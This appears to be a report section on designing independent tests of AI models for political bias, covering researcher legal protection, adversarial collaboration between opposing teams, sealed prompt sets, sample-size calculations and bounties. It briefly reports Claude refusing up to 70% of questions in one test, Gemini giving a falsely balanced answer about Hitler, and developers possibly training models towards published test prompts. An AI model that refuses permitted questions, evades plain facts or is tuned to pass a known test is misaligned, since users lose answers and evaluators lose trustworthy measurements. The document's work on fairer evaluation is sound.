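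Forum AI instead proposes private certification, like the LEED label for environmentally friendly buildings, which the building's owner pays for. An AI label paid for in the same way would bring back the problem that the Gujarat experiment solved, unless the money went through a common fund.

### Testing without an invitation

Evaluators who don't need a developer's permission are the most independent, but they have limited legal protection. Sending ordinary political questions through a paid API is usually safe, but realistic tests of the consumer app are riskier. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid automatically extracting ChatGPT's output. To learn how the app treats conservatives and liberals, a researcher may also have to create accounts with invented histories, which can break a company's rules on false information.

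In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that recorded the ads volunteers saw. Facebook said it had to act to protect users' privacy under an agreement with the FTC, but an FTC official publicly rejected that explanation. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms also relied on volunteers and a browser extension, so a developer could try to stop similar work by disabling researchers' accounts.

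Breaking a website's terms is not automatically a crime in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and a federal judge ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself violate the main federal law against computer hacking. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but a study of political slant is not clearly security research. Neither the ruling nor the policy protects a researcher from losing an account or being sued.

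In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for their research, provided they act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing harmful findings. The weakness of a voluntary promise is that the developer decides who counts as acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let independent bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers qualify.

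The European Union has gone further for social media and search engines. Under its Digital Services Act, national regulators can approve researchers, so the company doesn't choose them, and can order the largest platforms to give them data for studies of certain risks, including risks to elections. These rules apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, so they don't automatically cover every chatbot.

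A law for AI models could combine such a right with legal protection for people who test without asking. Researchers would need access to fixed versions of the consumer app, permission to automate their questions, and protection against having their accounts closed because of what they published. To study real conversations, they would also need safeguards for users' privacy. A developer might be justified in objecting to those studies on privacy grounds, but it would be much harder to justify that objection to tests using invented prompts about the minimum wage.

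## How would a test designed by political opponents work?

A progressive team and a conservative team would agree on the rules and write the questions. People from both parties would then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, so the developer would control neither the questions nor the grading. The test combines adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, with the ideological Turing test, in which a side's own supporters judge whether someone has stated their view fairly.

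### Adversarial collaboration

Researchers who disagree usually run separate studies and then criticise each other's work in print. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture published by the website Edge, calls this "angry science". He argues that bias enters when researchers choose which experiments to run, because they pick the ones they expect to support their view. Nobody has to hide or alter a result. *Keep your enemies close* adds that open-science rules can't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their favourite theory. A developer could likewise preregister its bias test, publish every prompt, and still have chosen a definition that its model happens to meet.

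In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design one study together. Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig published a procedure after a difficult dispute of their own, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. It works roughly like this:

1. The two sides choose an arbiter whom both trust.
2. They design an experiment and write down what each side predicts.
3. The arbiter keeps detailed records, which help to settle later arguments about who predicted what.
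4. Both sides accept in advance that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each may propose another one after seeing the results.

The last rule is there because people find excuses when they lose. Kahneman and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once tested their rival theories against each other. Each would agree beforehand that a certain result would count against their own theory, but when that result arrived, the loser would quickly find a reason why it didn't. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". A developer whose model did badly on an agreed test could probably find a flaw in the test too.

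In one of his collaborations, Kahneman studied regret. He had claimed that people blame themselves more for things they did than for things they failed to do, but Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people spend more time regretting what they did not do. Kahneman replied that such late regrets are wistful, not intense. The three ran an experiment together, and by Kahneman's account "everyone was wrong": late regret was mostly wistful but could also be intense. A joint test of political bias could easily end similarly, with the developer right about paired requests and its critics right about open questions.

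### Why these projects are rare and slow

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary study, often because the two sides took a long time to agree on definitions and methods. Serious conflict was rare. When tempers rose, an arbiter could pause the meeting or negotiate with each side in a separate email thread. Nobody rated the result below their usual work, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of those had reservations.

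These opinions probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration took part in the survey. Even among those who finished, only about a third clearly reported that anyone had changed their mind, and nobody said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own.

A test of political bias is therefore unlikely to end with both teams agreeing about a model. Its advantage is that neither team can dismiss the questions as the other side's invention. Ceci and colleagues, quoted in Mayo's *severity and adversarial collaborations*, argue that readers can trust the conclusions more because each side has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely.

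Collaborations between opponents can take years, and some never start. Kahneman invited two critics to run an experiment with him, but they refused, one of them because a public controversy would be more interesting. His joint paper with Gary Klein, who had much more faith in expert intuition, took six or seven years, and both men had to overcome objections from their own colleagues. That pace would be too slow for testing AI models, which developers replace every few months. The two teams would have to agree on a procedure once and then reuse it for each new model.

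Opponents have completed such projects on political subjects. Isch and colleagues list one on whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Its title ends with "The Answer Depends on the Question".

### The ideological Turing test

In the mathematician Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if people can't tell it from a human. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version in 2011, in which a person passes by arguing an opponent's view well enough that people who hold it believe the person does too. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass this test by describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". But the company's published test uses an AI grader, not people from either side.

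Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in Britain for three arguments in favour of their own position on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three that an opponent might give. Other participants then rated how strongly they agreed with each argument, without knowing who had written it. An imitation of an opponent's argument passed if people on the opposing side agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's arguments. According to Petrova (2026), in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

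These pass rates are more impressive than they seem. Roughly half of the genuine arguments would also fall below their own average, so even a perfect imitator would pass only about half the time. The imitators may have done better than that by choosing safe, familiar arguments, which can win wide agreement without showing much understanding of the view.

People don't always imitate their political opponents convincingly. In a 1972 study described by Econlib, students on each side of the Vietnam War debate rejected more statements supporting their own position when the other side had written them. But in the experiment reported in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, pretenders were as convincing as real members of each party. Because human performance varies this much, testers should mix human-written arguments in with the AI's and compare the two instead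 of setting a fixed pass mark.

### How AI models have done on similar tests

The closest study to an ideological Turing test of an AI model is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. In it, GPT-5.4 wrote the case for each side of 20 political issues. The participants who rated the texts knew that an AI had written them, but not which model or what instructions it had received. On a scale from 0 to 1, people on the conservative side gave the conservative case an average of 0.74, and people on the liberal side gave the liberal case 0.75. By this measure, the model stated both views about equally well.

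When the same model was given minimal instructions, however, its answers scored 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side, so a full test needs both kinds of request. The study also had no human-written arguments for comparison, so it can't show whether a real conservative would have scored higher than 0.74.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people felt that a model's ordinary answers represented them. Each of 1,209 Americans wrote their view on three questions and then rated the answers of eight models. The researchers grouped participants by viewpoint and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders' average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average. This shows that ordinary answers leave many people out, but a model might still state their views well if asked.

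Other studies measured something different:

- The news site 404 Media reported on an experiment in which AI models impersonated guests on the BBC's *Question Time*. A representative sample of 948 people in Britain judged the imitations more authentic than the guests' real answers, but the judges were not specifically the guests' own supporters.
- In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, GPT-4 wrote messages in the voice of US political parties. The messages rivalled those of human experts, but the study measured how well they persuaded readers, not whether party supporters recognised their own views.

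None of these studies asked a side's own supporters to compare unlabelled AI and human statements of their view.

### A protocol for political bias

Suppose a common fund, not a developer, appoints and pays a progressive team, a conservative team and an arbiter whom both teams accept. Before writing any questions, the teams decide what to measure and what each result would show. For example, they could agree that a model is biased if one side's requests get the worse answer at least twice as often as the other's.

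Each team then writes its own side's requests. On the minimum wage, the progressive team asks for a speech in favour of a rise, and the conservative team asks for one against it. This prevents either side from writing weak or silly requests on its opponents' behalf. Both teams also write open questions, such as whether the minimum wage should rise.

Each team may strike a limited share of the other's prompts, say 10%, without giving a reason, as lawyers in US courts can reject a few jurors. The limit stops a team from deleting every subject that might embarrass it. Strikes remove the most loaded or outlandish questions before anyone has seen the results. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* removed fringe questions only afterwards, which invites suspicion. The teams should publish the struck prompts so that readers can see what each side objected to.

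The arbiter splits the remaining prompts at random, publishes half and keeps the other half sealed. The arbiter can also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the contents. After each round, the arbiter publishes the sealed prompts and the teams write new ones. If a model scores much better on the published half than on the sealed half, that would be evidence that its developer trained it towards the test.

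The arbiter runs all models through their APIs under one declared configuration, with the same system prompt or none and the same length limit. It also puts the questions to each consumer app through new accounts with memory switched off. Since developers can see the sealed prompts as soon as their models receive them, the arbiter should finish the run within a few days and record the version of every model.

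Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans grade the answers with the models' names removed. AI graders can grade a larger set if their errors are measured against the human ratings. A pair of speeches passes only if most raters in each party find the two about equally good.

For open questions, raters should say whether the answer includes their side's case and states it fairly, rather than whether it represents their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a grader asked whether a whole answer represents one person's view often favours an answer that takes a single stance. An answer should pass only if both parties accept it, because participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* rated answers that took their own side about as fair as balanced ones.

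The teams register the main measure, the cut-offs and the rules for excluding answers before the run begins. Someone who doesn't know which model is which should then analyze the results. One arbiter in the survey by Isch and colleagues similarly worked without knowing which experimental condition the data came from.

The developer receives the report shortly before publication and may add a reply, but can't edit the text. Under the rule Kahneman and Hertwig adopted, each team could also propose one follow-up test. The developer could have the same right, which would let it test an objection instead of just stating it.

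### How many questions the test needs

A fair test can still be too small to separate two good models. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%. To tell such scores apart, testers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.97 × 0.03) / (0.97 − 0.94)² ≈ 745

independent pairs per model. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

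If each topic has nine pairs and results within a topic are modestly correlated (ρ = 0.2), the design effect of 2.6 raises the number of pairs needed to about 1,940, on 215 topics. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs would then be too few. With three pairs per topic, the design effect is 1.4 and about 1,040 pairs would be enough, but the teams would have to find nearly 350 topics.

| Scores to tell apart | Independent pairs per model | Pairs per model with nine per topic and ρ = 0.2 |
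|---|---|---|
| 94% and 97% | 745 | 1,940 |
| 85% and 88% | 2,030 | 5,290 |
| 95% and 96% | 6,740 | 17,530 |

The middle row may be the most realistic for human graders. A pair has to satisfy both parties, so fewer pairs will probably pass than with an AI grader, and a three-point gap is harder to detect when 85% of pairs pass than when 95% do. A one-point gap is barely worth pursuing. Comparing the models on each pair could reduce all these numbers somewhat, because every model answers the same prompts. But if the ranking is based on the sealed prompts, the sealed half must reach the required number by itself.

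If three Democrats and three Republicans graded each pair, 745 pairs from each of five models would require 22,350 verdicts. At five minutes per verdict and the $13 an hour that Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid, the raters would cost about $24,000, or about $63,000 with 1,940 pairs per model. Testing the apps as well would double that cost. A university or foundation could afford this, and the scale is feasible, since participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* read and rated AI answers 29,736 times. The two teams' own time may cost more than the raters.

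### What two political teams would miss

Two teams can expose only the biases that at least one of them cares about. If neither party's team asks about AI regulation or copyright, a model that favours the AI industry will pass. A second pair of teams, one made up of the industry's supporters and the other of its critics, could write those questions.

Many disputes also have more than two sides. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control, so a model could satisfy both teams while ignoring four of the six. Party is an imperfect guide to people's views. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general divide between liberals and conservatives. The researchers therefore grouped raters by their position on each issue instead of by party, and a bias test could do the same.

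The two-team format fits other countries even less well. The University of Copenhagen reports that the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain Danish parties when asked how to vote. A left team and a right team could discover that a model leans left, but might not notice that it prefers one left-wing party to another. Giving each party its own team quickly becomes unwieldy. Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, for example, would make 28 pairs of opponents.

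On factual questions, a test that rewards answers both sides like could penalize accurate answers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives an extreme example of false balance. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide, an answer Google quickly fixed. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* largely avoids the problem by using policy questions that depend on values. Its researchers expect raters to object to misleading arguments, which would encourage models to be accurate, but they have not tested this.

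A safer rule would have experts check factual claims separately and fail any answer with a serious error, even if both parties approve of it. Where the evidence is disputed, such as on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, the teams could agree beforehand on the range of credible estimates.

A team that wants to prove bias may also exaggerate it by trying hundreds of prompts on existing models and submitting only those that produced answers slanted against its side. Each prompt might be reasonable by itself, but together they would measure a model's worst behaviour rather than its usual behaviour. Striking 10% of the prompts would not correct this. The arbiter could add questions from real users, such as the Reddit posts used in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, and report the results for them separately.

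Raters can also exaggerate, by always calling the other side's speech better. To catch them, the arbiter could include some pairs in which an editor has deliberately weakened one speech. A rater who notices only when their own side gets the weaker speech is not judging fairly.

### When developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each reported weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

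A similar exchange on political bias would make it harder for a company to choose questions that suit its own model. It would be most useful for OpenAI's test, which covered no rival models. If OpenAI ran its questions on Claude and Gemini, readers would learn whether a score of about 0.1 is good.

As in Oostrom's drug trials, rivals have a reason to make each other look bad. They may also have a reason to be gentle, because a company that writes a harsh test can expect one in return, and every developer benefits if the public sees scores near 99%. On AI regulation and copyright, the companies largely share the same interests, so none of them has much reason to test whether a rival's model favours the industry.

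### Paying people to find bias

A bounty offers a prize to anyone who demonstrates a problem. In 2021, Twitter offered up to $3,500 for evidence of bias in the software that cropped users' photos. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

For political bias, a contestant could submit two opposing requests that get clearly unequal answers. Because a model's output is partly random, the organisers should require the difference to appear in, say, eight of ten new runs and to persist when the wording changes slightly. Thousands of contestants would try subjects and phrasings that two small teams would not think of.

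A bounty for examples of political bias can't show how common the bias is. Someone who tries 500 pairs of prompts on a model that fails 1% of the time will find about five failures. The organisers see the winning entries but not the hundreds of attempts that found nothing. If a developer pays for the bounty, it can also define bias narrowly or reject embarrassing entries, so outsiders should judge the entries.

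| Form of test | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two political teams | The developer's control over the definition, questions, settings and graders; training towards published prompts | Slants that both teams share or ignore; pressure towards false balance |
| Developers testing each other | Questions and graders chosen to suit the developer's own model | The wish to make a rival look bad; a shared interest in mild tests and in AI policy |
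| Public bounty | A narrow or mild choice of questions | Uncertainty about how common the bias is; the sponsor's control over rules and prizes |

The three forms could support one another. Winning bounty entries could suggest topics for the next round of sealed prompts, which the two teams could use to measure how often the problems found in those entries occur. Developers could run the published half on their own and each other's models before a release, while the sealed half remained a check on all of them.
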